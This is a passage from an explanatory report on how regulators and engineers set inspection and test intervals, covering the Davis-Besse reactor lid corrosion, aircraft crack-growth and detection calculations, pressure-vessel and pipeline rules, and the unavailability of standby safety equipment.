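- Nozzle breaks and cooling water escapes: 1 in 50 per year
- This leads to core damage: 1 in 370
- Added core-damage frequency: about 1 in 18,500 per year

That is more than five times the increase at which the NRC normally rejects a change to a plant. For the seven weeks alone, the agency put the added chance of core damage at 1 in 200,000. Scaling its annual figure to seven weeks gives about 1 in 140,000. Its guidance on temporary relaxations suggested a limit of 1 in 2 million. NRC officials said afterwards that they had allowed much higher risks at other plants for short periods.

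In March 2002, after the shutdown, workers cleared about 900 pounds of boric acid from the reactor's lid and found that acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick still held back the reactor's water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the emergency systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated that the lid could have lasted another 2 to 13 months. The agency's earlier risk estimate had left out corrosion, and GAO's consultants thought the remaining uncertainty was large enough to make that risk estimate of questionable value.

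The damage had been developing for at least four years and had produced many signs. Unexplained leakage had risen from 0.06 gallons a minute or less to between 0.15 and 0.25. Staff had cleaned boric acid out of the building's air coolers 28 times in under three years, and rust particles had collected in the radiation monitors' filters. But the leakage was below the NRC's limit of one gallon a minute, and the leak that made the hole was probably only 0.025 gallons a minute. The inspectors based at the plant did not know what the signs meant, and the NRC rated the plant green throughout.

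The damage was visible and there was a long time to detect it, but inspectors could barely reach the lid and had to look at it through 18 openings, each five inches by seven. For over a decade, FirstEnergy had put off a modification that would have improved access, mainly because of its cost.

In February 2003 the NRC ordered owners to inspect their reactor lids on a schedule based on how long and how hot each had run. The most vulnerable lids needed a visual check of the bare metal and an ultrasonic or similar test at every refuelling. Lids made with a more resistant alloy needed fewer inspections, and many owners bought them, although the order did not require new lids. In France, the cost of frequent inspections had already led the operator to replace lids once cracks appeared. Japan had replaced its most vulnerable lids before finding any cracks.

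FirstEnergy's replacement lid came from an unfinished plant in Michigan, and its nozzles were made of the same crack-prone alloy as the old ones. Inspectors found cracks in the new nozzles in 2010, and the following year the company installed a third lid with nozzles made of a crack-resistant alloy.

### Whether cost and schedule distorted the decision

The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, concluded in December 2002 that the agency had allowed the delay in large part to reduce the cost to FirstEnergy. The agency's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected this on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He replied that staff had allowed the delay only after the relevant experts agreed unanimously that there was no significant safety concern. The cracks were of the size and type the experts had predicted, and nobody had known about the corrosion,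 so Meserve considered the criticism hindsight.

An official in the Inspector General's office then told ENR, a construction trade magazine, that the report had not accused staff of giving too much weight to money or of sacrificing safety. GAO could not settle the matter because the NRC had kept no proper record of how it reached the decision and did not explain it in writing for a year. Meserve accepted that the staff should have documented it sooner.

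The company had a clear financial motive for delay. Replacement power during a normal refuelling cost it about $550,000 a day, so an extra month's shutdown would have cost around $16 million in power alone. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC to keep the plant running past December, and agreed to pay $28 million. The NRC had therefore based its judgment partly on false information from the company.

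Even so, the seven weeks probably made little difference to the damage. An inspection in December would have found nearly the same hole, and FirstEnergy would still have had to pay most of the $640 million that the shutdown and restart eventually cost. Cost and schedule did more harm earlier, when nobody was arguing about them. The company postponed improving access to the lid year after year, and during the 2000 refuelling its restart date left workers too little time to clean all the acid off. If the lid had been clean and they could have seen it clearly, they could have found the corrosion two years sooner.

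The December deadline was also a compromise with schedules. According to the Inspector General, staff chose it because five months gave owners time to plan a shutdown, but the staff then struggled to explain why 31 December was safer than 1 January. A regulator can defend a deadline more easily if it has written down beforehand how much risk it will accept during a delay and what evidence an owner must produce to get one. GAO recommended specific guidance for shutdown decisions, but the NRC refused, saying its existing guidance was sufficient.

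## Setting inspection intervals for damage that grows

A regulator that orders repeated inspections must also decide how often to require them. If the damage grows with use, engineers can calculate the interval from how fast it grows and how small a defect inspectors can find. In aviation, this calculation is called damage tolerance. The FAA's *Damage Tolerance Data for Repairs and Alterations* (2007) dates the requirement for new airliner types to 1978.

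Designers who use the damage-tolerance method assume that a part already has a crack when it leaves the factory, and then show that inspections will find the crack before it causes a failure. The FAA's rule, Section 25.571 of Title 14, requires them to show that fatigue, corrosion, manufacturing defects and accidental damage will not cause a catastrophic failure during the aircraft's operational life. They may skip the damage-tolerance calculation where it is impractical, as it can be for landing gear. Airlines then replace the part at a fixed age, whatever its condition.

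### From an assumed flaw to an interval

The calculation needs a growth law and two crack sizes. Most engineers start from the Paris law, named after the American engineer Paul Paris:

growth per flight = C × (stress range × √crack length)^m

C and m come from laboratory tests on the metal, and C here also absorbs the shape of the part. For aluminium, m is often between 3 and 4. If m is 4, a crack that doubles in length grows four times as fast, and the number of flights it takes to grow from one length to another is:

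flights = A × (1/starting length − 1/final length)

A combines the effects of the metal, the shape of the part and the loads. For an imaginary wing fitting, A is 40,000 when lengths are in millimetres, and we assume the new part has a 1.25 mm crack.

| Flights | Crack length |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 mm |
| 12,000 | 2 mm |
| 21,000 | 3.6 mm |
| 27,000 | 8 mm |
| 30,000 | 20 mm |

The crack grows more in its last 3,000 flights than in the first 27,000. Real calculations use computer programs that account for the changing loads of typical flights, but they usually show growth speeding up in the same way.

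The detectable size, here 2 mm, is the smallest crack that an average inspector can reliably find with the chosen method. The critical size, here 20 mm, is the crack length at which the part could only just carry the highest load the rules require it to withstand. A part with a critical crack may survive many ordinary flights and then break in a severe gust.

The time between these two sizes is the detection window. The engineer divides it by a safety factor to get the inspection interval:

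- Detection window: 30,000 − 12,000 = 18,000 flights
- Interval with a factor of 3: 18,000 ÷ 3 = 6,000 flights

The FAA's *Fatigue Management Programs for In-Service Issues* (2011) sets the factor at no less than 2, so that inspectors have at least two chances to find the crack. The factor also has to cover errors in the growth calculation. AFGROW's *Required Periods Of Safe Damage Growth*, part of an online engineering handbook, states that the structure must withstand a period of use longer than the planned interval.

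The inspections have to continue even if the first one finds nothing, because a crack just under 2 mm could still be there. After each clean inspection, the engineer assumes there is one and restarts the count of 18,000 flights.

The interval is much more sensitive to some inputs than to others:

| Change to the example | Detection window | Inspections certain to fall within it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18,000 flights | 3 |
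| Part survives a 40 mm crack | 19,000 | 3 |
| Stress 10% higher than assumed | 12,300 | 2 |
| Stress 20% higher than assumed | 8,700 | 1 |
| Inspectors can find only 4 mm cracks | 8,000 | 1 |

Making the part strong enough to survive a crack twice as long adds only 1,000 flights, because the crack is growing fast by then. Finding cracks at 2 mm rather than 4 mm adds 10,000. An airline that wants fewer inspections may therefore do better to buy a more sensitive probe than a stronger part.

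### When to look for the first time

Engineers set the age for the first inspection separately because, unlike a part that has just been inspected, a new part might have left the factory with a flaw whose largest possible size is smaller or larger than the detectable size. The criteria for this first inspection date from a rule in the Federal Register (1998).

If a single part carries the whole load, the FAA wants the engineer to assume it has the largest flaw that manufacturing or service damage would probably cause, often called a rogue flaw. The same applies where several parts share the load, unless the engineer can show that ordinary maintenance would reveal the failure of one before the others break. EASA's *CS 25.571 Damage tolerance and fatigue evaluation of structure* (2017), the European rule, treats both cases much the same. For other structure, the FAA also accepts a first-inspection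 age based on fatigue tests, which measure how long a sound part takes to crack.

In the example, the assumed flaw becomes critical after 30,000 flights. The US Air Force first inspects no later than halfway through that period, which here means by 15,000 flights. Repeat inspections every 6,000 flights would follow at 21,000 and 27,000, giving inspectors three chances to find the crack. But if a badly drilled hole left a 2 mm crack in the new part, the crack would become critical at 18,000 flights, and inspectors would have only one chance to find it. The FAA also accepts a simpler and more cautious schedule, in which the first inspection comes after one repeat interval, or 6,000 flights in this case.

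When cracks have already appeared in service, engineers can use those findings instead. For small aircraft, the FAA typically accepts a first inspection at the age when the chance of a crack reaches 1 in 1,000. The wing fitting in the third section had a characteristic life of 68,900 flights and a shape of 4, so 1 in 1,000 would have a dangerous crack by about 12,250 flights. Small cracks appear earlier, so the first inspection would have to come earlier too. The FAA insists that service findings override the theory. If mechanics find cracks at 5,000 hours, the first inspection must come well before then, even if the analysis gives a later age.

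The loss of UPS Flight 2976 shows that fatigue cracks can develop before the first detailed inspection is due. The NTSB's preliminary report described fatigue cracks in the lugs of the mount that held the left engine's pylon to the wing. The aircraft had made 21,043 flights, and the first special detailed inspection of those lugs was not due until 29,200. Mechanics had inspected the mount visually in October 2021, four years before the accident.

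### How often inspectors miss a crack

The probability of detecting a crack depends on its size, so a detection rate means little unless the size is given. To measure this probability, testers make a set of specimens with cracks of known length, mix in some uncracked ones, and have several inspectors examine them all. They plot the share of cracks found against length. A common standard is the length at which testers can be 95 percent confident that inspectors find at least 90 percent of cracks.

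Finding 29 out of 29 cracks of a given size is just enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that an inspector detects at least 90 percent of cracks that size. An inspector with a true detection rate of 90 percent would find all 29 less than 5 percent of the time (0.9^29 = 0.047). The rule of three applies here too, with missed cracks in place of failures. If the inspector misses one crack, the testers need 46 specimens instead of 29.

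Inspectors usually do worse in the field than in trials. In a trial, they work at a bench on clean specimens and know that some contain planted cracks, but in a hangar they may be lying in a wing at night, looking through sealant for something they have never found. Rarity alone also makes people miss more of what they are looking for. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

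The FAA therefore accepts a published detection rate only if the same standard of staff, equipment, lighting and cleanliness can reasonably be expected at every inspection. It also tells applicants to consider whether paint covers the area, whether mechanics must remove fasteners, and whether removing them could damage the holes and start new cracks.

Repeated inspections help much less if they share a weakness. At a detection rate of 90 percent, three independent inspections miss 1 crack in 1,000, but three that all miss the same cracks miss 1 in 10. Most cases probably lie in between. Suppose 5 percent of cracks are in a corner that the probe cannot reach, and inspectors find 94.7 percent of the rest, so the average is still 90 percent. Three inspections will then miss about 1 crack in 20, nearly all of them in that corner, and ten inspections will miss about as many. Changing the method,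 the direction of approach or the inspector will usually help more than shortening the interval.

In May 2021, engineers on the Interstate 40 bridge at Memphis happened to notice that a main steel beam had fractured almost completely. A drone video from May 2019 already showed the damage. The same inspector had missed the fracture in both Arkansas's 2019 and 2020 inspections.

Even a good inspection programme misses some cracks. If inspectors find 90 percent of cracks and report 18, about two more probably remain in the fleet. The FAA accepts that inspections are never reliable enough to find every crack, and treats a growing number of reports as a sign that undetected cracks are increasing too. At some point it orders shorter inspection intervals or replacement of the part throughout the fleet.

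### Half the remaining life

Refineries and chemical plants use a simpler rule for pressure vessels. API 510, the American Petroleum Institute's inspection code, sets the interval for internal inspections at half the vessel's remaining life or ten years, whichever is shorter. The remaining life is the spare wall thickness divided by the corrosion rate.

Suppose a vessel's wall is 12 mm thick, needs to be at least 8 mm, and loses 0.25 mm a year:

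- Remaining life: (12 − 8) ÷ 0.25 = 16 years
- Next inspection: in 8 years

If corrosion continues at the same rate, the following inspections will come four years later and then two years after that, so they become more frequent as the wall thins. Once less than four years of life remain, the code lets the owner wait the whole remaining life before the next inspection, up to two years.

The rule amounts to a safety factor of 2 on the corrosion rate. If the vessel were losing 0.5 mm a year, twice the estimated rate, its wall would reach the minimum thickness just as the next inspection came due. At any faster rate, it would reach the minimum before the inspection. The owner can measure every input to the formula, and each inspection corrects the rate used to set the next interval. But the rule assumes that the measured points represent the whole wall, which was the mistake at the Philadelphia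 refinery. It also suits thinning better than cracking, since a crack can go through a wall of full thickness. Nor does it account for how harmful a leak would be, so a vessel of water gets the same interval as a vessel of acid with the same remaining life.

### Risk-based inspection

API 580 and API 581 correct that last weakness by taking the consequences of a leak into account. API 580 sets out the principles, and API 581 gives a way to calculate the numbers:

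probability of failure = typical rate for such equipment × damage factor × rating of the site's management

The damage factor rises with the time since the last inspection, and it rises more slowly after a thorough inspection than after a superficial one. The analyst multiplies the probability of failure by its consequences to get the risk, and schedules the next inspection before the risk passes a limit the owner has set.

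API 581's typical rate for a pressure vessel is about 3 failures per 100,000 years. At sites with average management, two vessels with a damage factor of 50 would each have about a 0.0015 chance of failing in a year. If a failure would cost $10 million at one and $100,000 at the other, the risks are about $15,000 and $150 a year. With a risk limit of $10,000 a year, the first vessel is overdue for inspection, while the second could become 65 times as likely to fail before it needed inspection.

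API 510 lets owners use such an analysis in place of the half-life and ten-year limits. They can then spend less time opening harmless vessels and more on dangerous ones. But the interval then depends on a model that outsiders may have trouble checking, run by a company that saves money when the interval is long. The model also covers only the kinds of damage that somebody has entered. An analyst who listed the Philadelphia elbow as ordinary steel would have calculated a low probability of failure and given it a long interval.

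### Intervals fixed by law

In 2002, Congress set a maximum inspection interval of seven years for gas transmission pipelines in places where a rupture could hurt many people. Operators inspect the pipe by sending an instrument through it, testing it at high pressure, or surveying it from above ground and digging at suspicious points. They must inspect it again sooner if a known defect could become dangerous within the seven years. An operator whose analysis supports a longer interval may delay the full inspection, but must still do a narrower check for corrosion by the seventh year.

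GAO recommended in 2006 that Congress let operators set intervals by risk instead, arguing that inspecting every seven years is too often for many pipelines. The argument for a fixed limit is that an inspector can enforce it by checking a date, and an owner can't extend it with an optimistic calculation. However, inspecting on time does not help if the method cannot find the defect. In September 2010 a gas pipeline in San Bruno, California, burst at a faulty weld and killed eight people. The owner had relied on a survey method that looks for corrosion and does not detect bad welds.

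Legal intervals also tend to follow working schedules. After a Boeing 737 suffered explosive decompression in 1988, Congress told the FAA to examine older airliners and their records, starting in each aircraft's 14th year in service. The FAA proposed doing so every five years. Its final rule, *Aging Airplane Safety* (2002), changed this to seven so that the visits would fit airlines' heavy maintenance more closely. These visits check that the airline's maintenance is adequate, and the crack inspections continue on their own calculated schedule. A calendar would be a poor basis for the crack inspections because an aircraft that makes eight flights a day reaches the end of the 6,000-flight interval in about two years, while one that makes two a day takes about eight.

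Inspectors have normally checked American bridges every 24 months since 1971. The 1967 collapse of the Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio, which killed 46 people, led to the inspection programme. A steel link had broken from a crack about 2.5 mm deep, inside a joint where nobody could have seen it without taking the joint apart. The critical size was smaller than the detectable size, so no inspection interval would have been short enough to prevent the collapse. The programme has surely caught a great deal of other damage since.

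Since 2022 the rule has allowed for differences between bridges:

| Bridge | Longest interval between routine inspections |
|---|---|
| A main component in serious condition or worse, or serious erosion around the foundations | 12 months |
| Most others | 24 months |
| Good condition, and meets a list of other criteria | 48 months |
| State has an approved method of assessing each bridge's risk | up to 72 months |

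This keeps a simple limit for states that want one and gives the others a reason to analyse their bridges. States can move inspectors from sound bridges to poor ones. But a condition rating describes deterioration that someone has already seen, so it can miss a design error like the I-35W bridge's. A longer interval also gives a missed crack more time to grow.

### What breaks the calculation

A wrong growth model is the most obvious danger. In the Paris law with m at 4, a 20 percent error in the stress more than halves the detection window. The model may also assume one crack when there are several, and neighbouring cracks can make each other grow faster. ARAC, a committee through which the aviation industry advises the FAA, studied this problem for the agency in *Transport Airplane Metallic and Composite Structures Working Group* (2023). The FAA had seen parts in service with several cracks,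 and worried that manufacturers were setting intervals as if there were only one.

The group's twelve voting companies agreed to add a definition and a sentence on the problem to the guidance for new designs. That guidance has no section on calculating repeat intervals, and the FAA's method is in a separate document on in-service fatigue problems. All four airlines wanted to add a section on intervals, and the FAA and the foreign regulators supported them, but all eight manufacturers voted against it. Five of the manufacturers argued that the existing guidance was sufficient and that repeat intervals were a general matter outside the group's task. The airlines have to carry out the inspections, so their wish for clearer rules deserves some weight.

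If two parts share a load, an airline can let the first break and rely on the second until an inspection finds the break. Suppose the first breaks at 40,000 flights and the second would then last another 8,000. Dividing that remaining life by a safety factor of 2 gives an inspection interval of 4,000 flights. But the second part cracks slowly even while the first is intact, so the later the first breaks, the less life the second has left. The FAA therefore allows such an interval only until the aircraft reaches a set number of flights, in this case between 20,000 and 40,000 depending on how cautious the analysis is.

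In May 1977 the tailplane of a Dan-Air Boeing 707 broke off on approach to Lusaka, Zambia, and all six people aboard died. The designers had included a backup load path in case the upper part of the tailplane's rear spar failed. When fatigue broke that part, the rest of the spar could not carry the load for long enough. The recommended inspections were unlikely to reveal the crack before the part broke. The FAA's guidance warns about this kind of design, which people believe is safe after one failure but which is unsafe because that failure is hard to detect.

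Damage can also start in places that inspectors do not check. In 1980 a China Airlines Boeing 747 scraped its tail on a runway, and mechanics covered the scratched skin with a metal patch. Cracks grew from the scratches under the patch, where an inspector outside the aircraft could not see them. The aircraft broke up over the Taiwan Strait in 2002, killing all 225 people aboard. Even a sound repair can lead to damage in nearby parts, because the stronger part may pass more load to them. When one part of an aircraft type has dangerous fatigue, the FAA wants other fatigue-prone parts inspected too, because parts made from similar materials and by similar methods tend to crack at similar ages.

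The last danger is that damage becomes critical between inspections. A row of rivet holes in an old fuselage may develop dozens of tiny cracks at about the same time, and these can suddenly join up. If the cracks in the example became critical at 3 mm because of their neighbours, the detection window would fall from 18,000 flights to about 6,700, long enough to guarantee one inspection. If they joined up at 2 mm, there would be no detection window.

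The FAA calls this widespread fatigue damage and considers it certain in any aircraft that flies long enough without intervention. It does not let manufacturers rely on inspection alone. They must test a full-scale structure, set a limit on the number of flights or hours for each aircraft of that type, and specify any replacements needed to reach that limit safely. Until the test is finished, no aircraft may make more than half as many flights as the test has simulated.

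## Setting test intervals for safety equipment that waits unused

Standby safety equipment can fail without anyone noticing until it is tested or needed. A pump's bearing can seize, a relief valve can corrode shut, and dirt can block the sensor of a shutdown system. A growing crack gives inspectors some time to find it before the part breaks, and they can divide that detection window by a safety factor to set the inspection interval. Hidden failures have no such window, so the test interval has to limit how long the equipment can stay broken.

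### Half an interval, on average

Suppose an emergency pump fails at a constant rate of 2 per million hours, and mechanics test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The chance that it fails during the year is 0.000002 × 8,760 = 0.0175. The failure is about equally likely to come at any point in the year, so on average it goes unnoticed for half of it. The share of time for which the pump is dead, called its unavailability, is therefore:

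unavailability = failure rate × test interval ÷ 2 = 0.0088

If an emergency comes at a random moment, there is about a 1 in 114 chance that the pump won't work. Process engineers call this the average probability of failure on demand, or PFD. The formula is an approximation that works well when the result is small, and it assumes that each test and repair leaves the pump as good as new.

An unavailability of 0.0088 averages 77 hours a year, but a pump's downtime comes in rare, long stretches. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, use the same rate and interval and find that, on average, about 56 years will pass before a test finds that the unit has failed. By then it will have been out of service for about six months. Someone who looks after one pump could spend a whole career without seeing it fail a test. An owner of 25 such pumps should find a failed one about every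 two years, and is therefore much more likely to notice if the assumed failure rate is wrong.

### Two pumps and their shared failures

Now add a second pump that can do the whole job alone. Squaring 0.0088 gives 0.00008, but this is too low if mechanics test both pumps on the same day. Each pump is most likely to be dead just before its test, and those periods then coincide. The correct formula for two independent units tested together is:

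both dead = (failure rate × test interval)² ÷ 3 = 0.0175² ÷ 3 = 0.0001

On paper, the second pump has made the system 86 times as reliable. But suppose 5 percent of each pump's failures have a common cause that disables the other as well:

- Shared failures: 0.05 × 0.0088 = 0.00044
- Independent failures: (0.95 × 0.0175)² ÷ 3 = 0.00009
- Total: 0.00053

The improvement is now only about 17-fold, and shared failures account for more than 80 percent of the remaining unavailability. A third identical pump would lower the total only to 0.00044, because the shared causes would disable it too. Lundteigen and Rausand get a similar result for a group of three units in which two must work. If a tenth of failures are shared, those shared failures make up about 87 percent of the group's unavailability.

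Shared failures also reduce the benefit of testing more often:

| Arrangement | Yearly test | Six-monthly test | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pump | 0.0088 | 0.0044 | 2 times |
| Two pumps, fully independent | 0.00010 | 0.00003 | 4 times |
| Two pumps, 5% of failures shared | 0.00053 | 0.00024 | 2.2 times |

An owner can get most of that last improvement without extra tests by testing the two pumps six months apart. Each pump still has one test a year, but mechanics now test one of the pair every six months, so they find a shared failure in half the time. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the US nuclear industry's trade association, gives formulas for such staggered tests in its *Risk-Informed Method for Control of Surveillance Frequencies* (2007). With the numbers above, the formulas give a lower total of about 0.00028. Staggering works only if mechanics who find one pump dead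 check the other immediately.

### When more tests do harm

The formula suggests that an owner should test as often as possible. But many tests put the equipment out of action while they last. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare add this lost time to the calculation, along with the time for repairs. If each test disables the single pump for four hours, and repairs are left out for simplicity, the result is:

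| Test interval | Hours a year dead and unnoticed | Hours a year under test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 | 209 | 210 |
| 1 month | 6 | 48 | 54 |
| 12 weeks | 18 | 17 | 35 |
| 6 months | 38 | 8 | 46 |
| 1 year | 77 | 4 | 81 |

Weekly tests would leave the plant without its pump for more than twice as long as yearly tests. The best interval is √(2 × hours per test ÷ failure rate), which here is 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks. The exact choice matters little, since any interval from 6 to 24 weeks keeps the total time without the pump at or below 44 hours. If the plant shuts down for the test, or the pump can still start during it, the time spent testing doesn't count toward that total.

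How a plant handles repairs can matter more than how often it tests. Lundteigen and Rausand consider a pair of units that each fail once in a million hours, with yearly tests and repairs that last a month. If the crew disconnects both units to repair one and the plant keeps running, repairs add 0.00146 to the unavailability, while hidden failures add 0.00003. The crew can avoid nearly all of the unavailability from repairs by disconnecting only the failed unit or stopping the plant.

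Tests also wear equipment out, and people make mistakes during them. When the Three Mile Island accident began in March 1979, the emergency feedwater pumps started as designed, but no water reached the steam generators because a valve was shut on each line. Workers had probably left both valves shut after a test two days earlier, and operators took eight minutes to discover that they were closed. At the Buncefield fuel depot in England in December 2005, a tank gauge stuck, and petrol overflowed and exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The tank had a separate high-level switch, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position.

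On the other hand, testing helps keep some equipment working. NEI points out that a test can lubricate bearings and clean oxidation off electrical contacts. If an owner tests such equipment less often, its failure rate may rise, and the formula will then underestimate the effect of the longer interval.

### Safety integrity levels in process plants

Refineries and chemical plants use the international standard IEC 61511 for automatic safety systems, such as one that shuts a valve when a tank is nearly full. The standard sorts them into safety integrity levels (SILs). For systems that have to act less than about once a year, the levels are bands of average unavailability:

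| Level | Average unavailability |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 |
| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 |

The required level depends on how often the system will have to act and how often the owner can tolerate an accident. If a tank's ordinary controls fail once in 10 years, and the owner will accept an overflow once in 2,000 years, the safety system must fail on no more than 1 demand in 200. That is an unavailability of 0.005, which falls within SIL 2.

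A safety system works only if its sensor, logic unit and valve all work, so their unavailabilities add up. Suppose the sensor contributes 0.0015, the logic unit 0.0003 and a valve tested yearly 0.0088. The total is 0.0106, which only reaches SIL 1. Testing the valve every six months would reduce the total to 0.0062, which reaches SIL 2 but is still not enough for this tank. Testing it every three months would reduce the total to 0.0040. The test interval is therefore part of the safety claim, and if the owner postpones a test, the system will be less reliable than the designers calculated.

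In addition to the calculation, the standard requires minimum amounts of redundancy, as well as controls on design and software errors, which the failure rates usually leave out.

### Latent failures in aircraft

Aircraft makers have long set compulsory checks for hidden failures, and the FAA calls these checks certification maintenance requirements. Until recently, the FAA's general rule on aircraft systems did not require them. According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the old rules could also allow a design in which, after one undetected failure, a single further failure would cause a catastrophe.

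The new rule took effect in September 2024. Designers must eliminate significant latent failures where practical, and otherwise keep the time they can stay hidden to a minimum. If two failures together would be catastrophic, and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must show three things:

1. Adding further protection is impractical.
2. Once the hidden failure is present, the remaining chance of catastrophe is no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour.
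3. The chance that the hidden failure is present is no more than 1 in 1,000.

The FAA first proposed applying the 1 in 1,000 limit to every significant latent failure. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even where three or four other failures also had to happen. The FAA moved the general limit into its guidance as one acceptable way to comply.

The guidance multiplies the failure rate by the full time between checks, so it limits the risk at the end of the interval rather than the average risk over it. To keep that risk to 1 in 1,000, a part that fails twice in a million flight hours would need a check every 500 flight hours, or about every two months on an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year.

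Meeting these two limits is not enough, because 1 in 1,000 times 1 in 100,000 is 1 in 100 million, ten times the usual limit for a catastrophic failure. The FAA therefore expects designers to balance the two probabilities. If the second failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, the chance that the first is present must be no more than 1 in 10,000, which would require a check every 50 flight hours.

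Few airlines could work with an interval like that. The FAA prefers reliable monitors that report a failure as it happens or, as a second choice, automatic self-tests, for example at power-up. It considers periodic checks by mechanics undesirable where such monitoring is practical. It will also accept a longer interval if more frequent checks would require complicated work beside the runway, where mechanics are more likely to make mistakes.

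### Nuclear plants that set their own intervals

A nuclear plant's licence used to fix the interval for most tests of safety equipment, and the owner had to apply to the NRC to change one. Under the NRC's risk-informed programme, the licence still says which tests the plant must do, but the plant can set how often. The NRC's own guidance on such changes is Regulatory Guide 1.177, which it revised in *An Approach for Plant-Specific, Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2021). Plants follow the detailed method by NEI:

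1. Check whether the plant has promised the NRC to keep the present interval.
2. Choose a new interval, normally the next step up, such as from monthly to quarterly.
3. Calculate the added risk with the plant's computer model, raising the shared failures as well as the independent ones.
4. Repeat the calculation with the failure rates tripled.
5. Put the results to a panel of plant staff, together with the equipment's test history and the maker's advice.
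6. Watch how the equipment performs afterwards, and go back to the old interval if the longer one is causing failures.

A single change may raise the frequency of core damage by no more than 1 in 1 million per year, and all the changes together by no more than 1 in 100,000 per year.

Limerick, a plant in Pennsylvania, was an early applicant to the programme. In its *Request for Additional Information on Limerick's License Amendment Request*, the NRC asked which of two methods the plant would use to classify equipment as having high or low safety significance. Plants in the programme keep their calculations on file for NRC audits and do not have to submit each one for approval.

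Suppose that once every 10 years a reactor needs the pair of pumps with 5 percent shared failures, and that the core is damaged in 1 of every 50 cases in which both pumps fail. The plant now tests both pumps every three months.

| New interval | Added core damage per million years | With failure rates tripled |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 1 year | 0.83 | 3.5 |

The limit is 1, so a six-month interval and a yearly one both pass the main calculation. The six-month interval also narrowly passes the check, but the yearly one clearly fails it. NEI would still let the panel approve the yearly test if there were good reasons to think the tripled rates were too pessimistic, such as long experience with similar pumps tested at longer intervals.

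The method requires only weak evidence for a further extension. The plant needs three successful tests in a row if the current interval is six months or less, and two if it is longer. Three successes are consistent with a failure chance of up to 63 percent per test, by the calculation behind the rule of three. NEI accepts that changes in failure rates take a long time to show, and advises plants to track signs such as a pump's flow and pressure or the time a valve takes to close. The NRC's audits are important because the panel consists of the plant's own staff and lower cost is an accepted reason for proposing a change.

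Plants have used this freedom widely. In 2018 the NRC reversed a violation finding. NEI's *NRC Grants Plants Flexibility in Maintenance Checks* reports that the finding would have put 270 changes through a further review.

### What a passed test can miss

Many tests exercise only part of the equipment. A refinery that cannot stop production may move an emergency valve through a fraction of its travel, which shows that the valve is not stuck but not that it will close tightly. Suppose the yearly test can reveal 90 percent of a valve's failures, and the other 10 percent come to light only in an overhaul every ten years. With the same failure rate as the pump:

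- Failures the test reveals: 0.9 × 0.0088 = 0.0079
- Failures only the overhaul reveals: 0.1 × 0.000002 × 87,600 ÷ 2 = 0.0088
- Total: 0.0167

The 10 percent of failures that the test misses cause more than half of the unavailability. Testing twice as often would reduce total unavailability by only about a quarter, so the owner would do better to improve the test or overhaul the equipment sooner.

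Some faults are present from the start, and routine tests will not find them. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes treat these faults as adding a fixed amount to the equipment's unavailability, whatever the test interval. Analysts have trouble estimating this amount because years of clean test results contain no information about it.

Equipment can also pass every test and then fail in an emergency because the emergency is harsher than the tests. In June 1985 the Davis-Besse plant lost its normal feedwater, and an operator pressed the wrong buttons and shut two emergency feedwater valves. Neither would reopen because their motor controls were set wrongly for opening against the high water pressure, which earlier tests had not applied. Workers had to open the valves by hand. The two valves were meant to back each other up, but both had the same wrong setting and had passed the same test.

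The NRC later told plants to show that such valves would work under emergency conditions by testing them at full pressure where practical. Realistic tests are expensive and disruptive, so plants run them rarely. An NRC inspection procedure issued in May 2026 tells inspectors to concentrate on these tests, including full-flow tests of important pumps, during refuelling shutdowns.

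## Changing an interval as service experience comes in

Designers set the first inspection intervals for a new type before anybody has used it for long. Ten or twenty years later, its owners have thousands of inspection results, most of them clean, and ask to inspect less often. They may well be right, since the first intervals were usually cautious guesses, but a clean record can be much weaker evidence than it looks.

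### How much a clean record proves

Suppose mechanics have inspected 60 wing fittings at 6,000 flights and found no cracks. By the rule of three, up to 5 percent of such fittings could be cracked at that age. The owners want to move the first inspection to 9,000 flights, an age that none of the 60 has reached. If the cracks follow a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of 4, the usual figure for aluminium, moving the inspection from 6,000 to 9,000 flights multiplies the expected number of cracks by about five (1.5^4).

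| 60 fittings, all clean at | Share that could be cracked by 6,000 flights | By 9,000 | By 12,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 flights | 5% | 22% | 55% |
| 9,000 flights | 1% | 5% | 15% |
| 12,000 flights | 0.3% | 1.6% | 5% |

More than a fifth of the fittings could therefore be cracked by the proposed age, consistent with the owners' record. Older fittings provide far better evidence. With this shape, one clean fitting at 12,000 flights is as much evidence as 16 clean fittings at 6,000.

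These figures assume that the inspections would have found any crack. If inspectors find only half the cracks, the 60 results provide about as much evidence as 30 perfect inspections. If they used a method that can't detect this kind of damage, the results provide no evidence about it.

A clean record is even less useful for setting a repeat interval, because the interval depends on how fast cracks grow. In the earlier example of a growing crack, lengthening the interval from 6,000 to 9,000 flights would leave time for two inspections instead of three. At a detection rate of 90 percent, independent inspections would then miss 1 crack in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. A thousand clean inspections could show that cracks are rare, but to show that cracks grow slowly, engineers need to measure real cracks or the loads in flight.

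Wear is easier to judge because each inspection produces a measurement. If a brake disc was expected to lose 2 mm between inspections but has lost only 1 mm each time, its owner has a direct argument for lengthening the interval.

### Lengthening an interval in steps

F. Stanley Nowlan and Howard Heap of United Airlines described a way of learning from older units in their 1978 report *Reliability-Centered Maintenance*. They called it age exploration. For a part whose failure could be catastrophic, a cautious version would go like this:

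1. Inspect a sample of the oldest and hardest-worked units, including some from each climate and operator. Take retired units apart completely.
2. Record all damage, however small, along with the number of units inspected and the method used.
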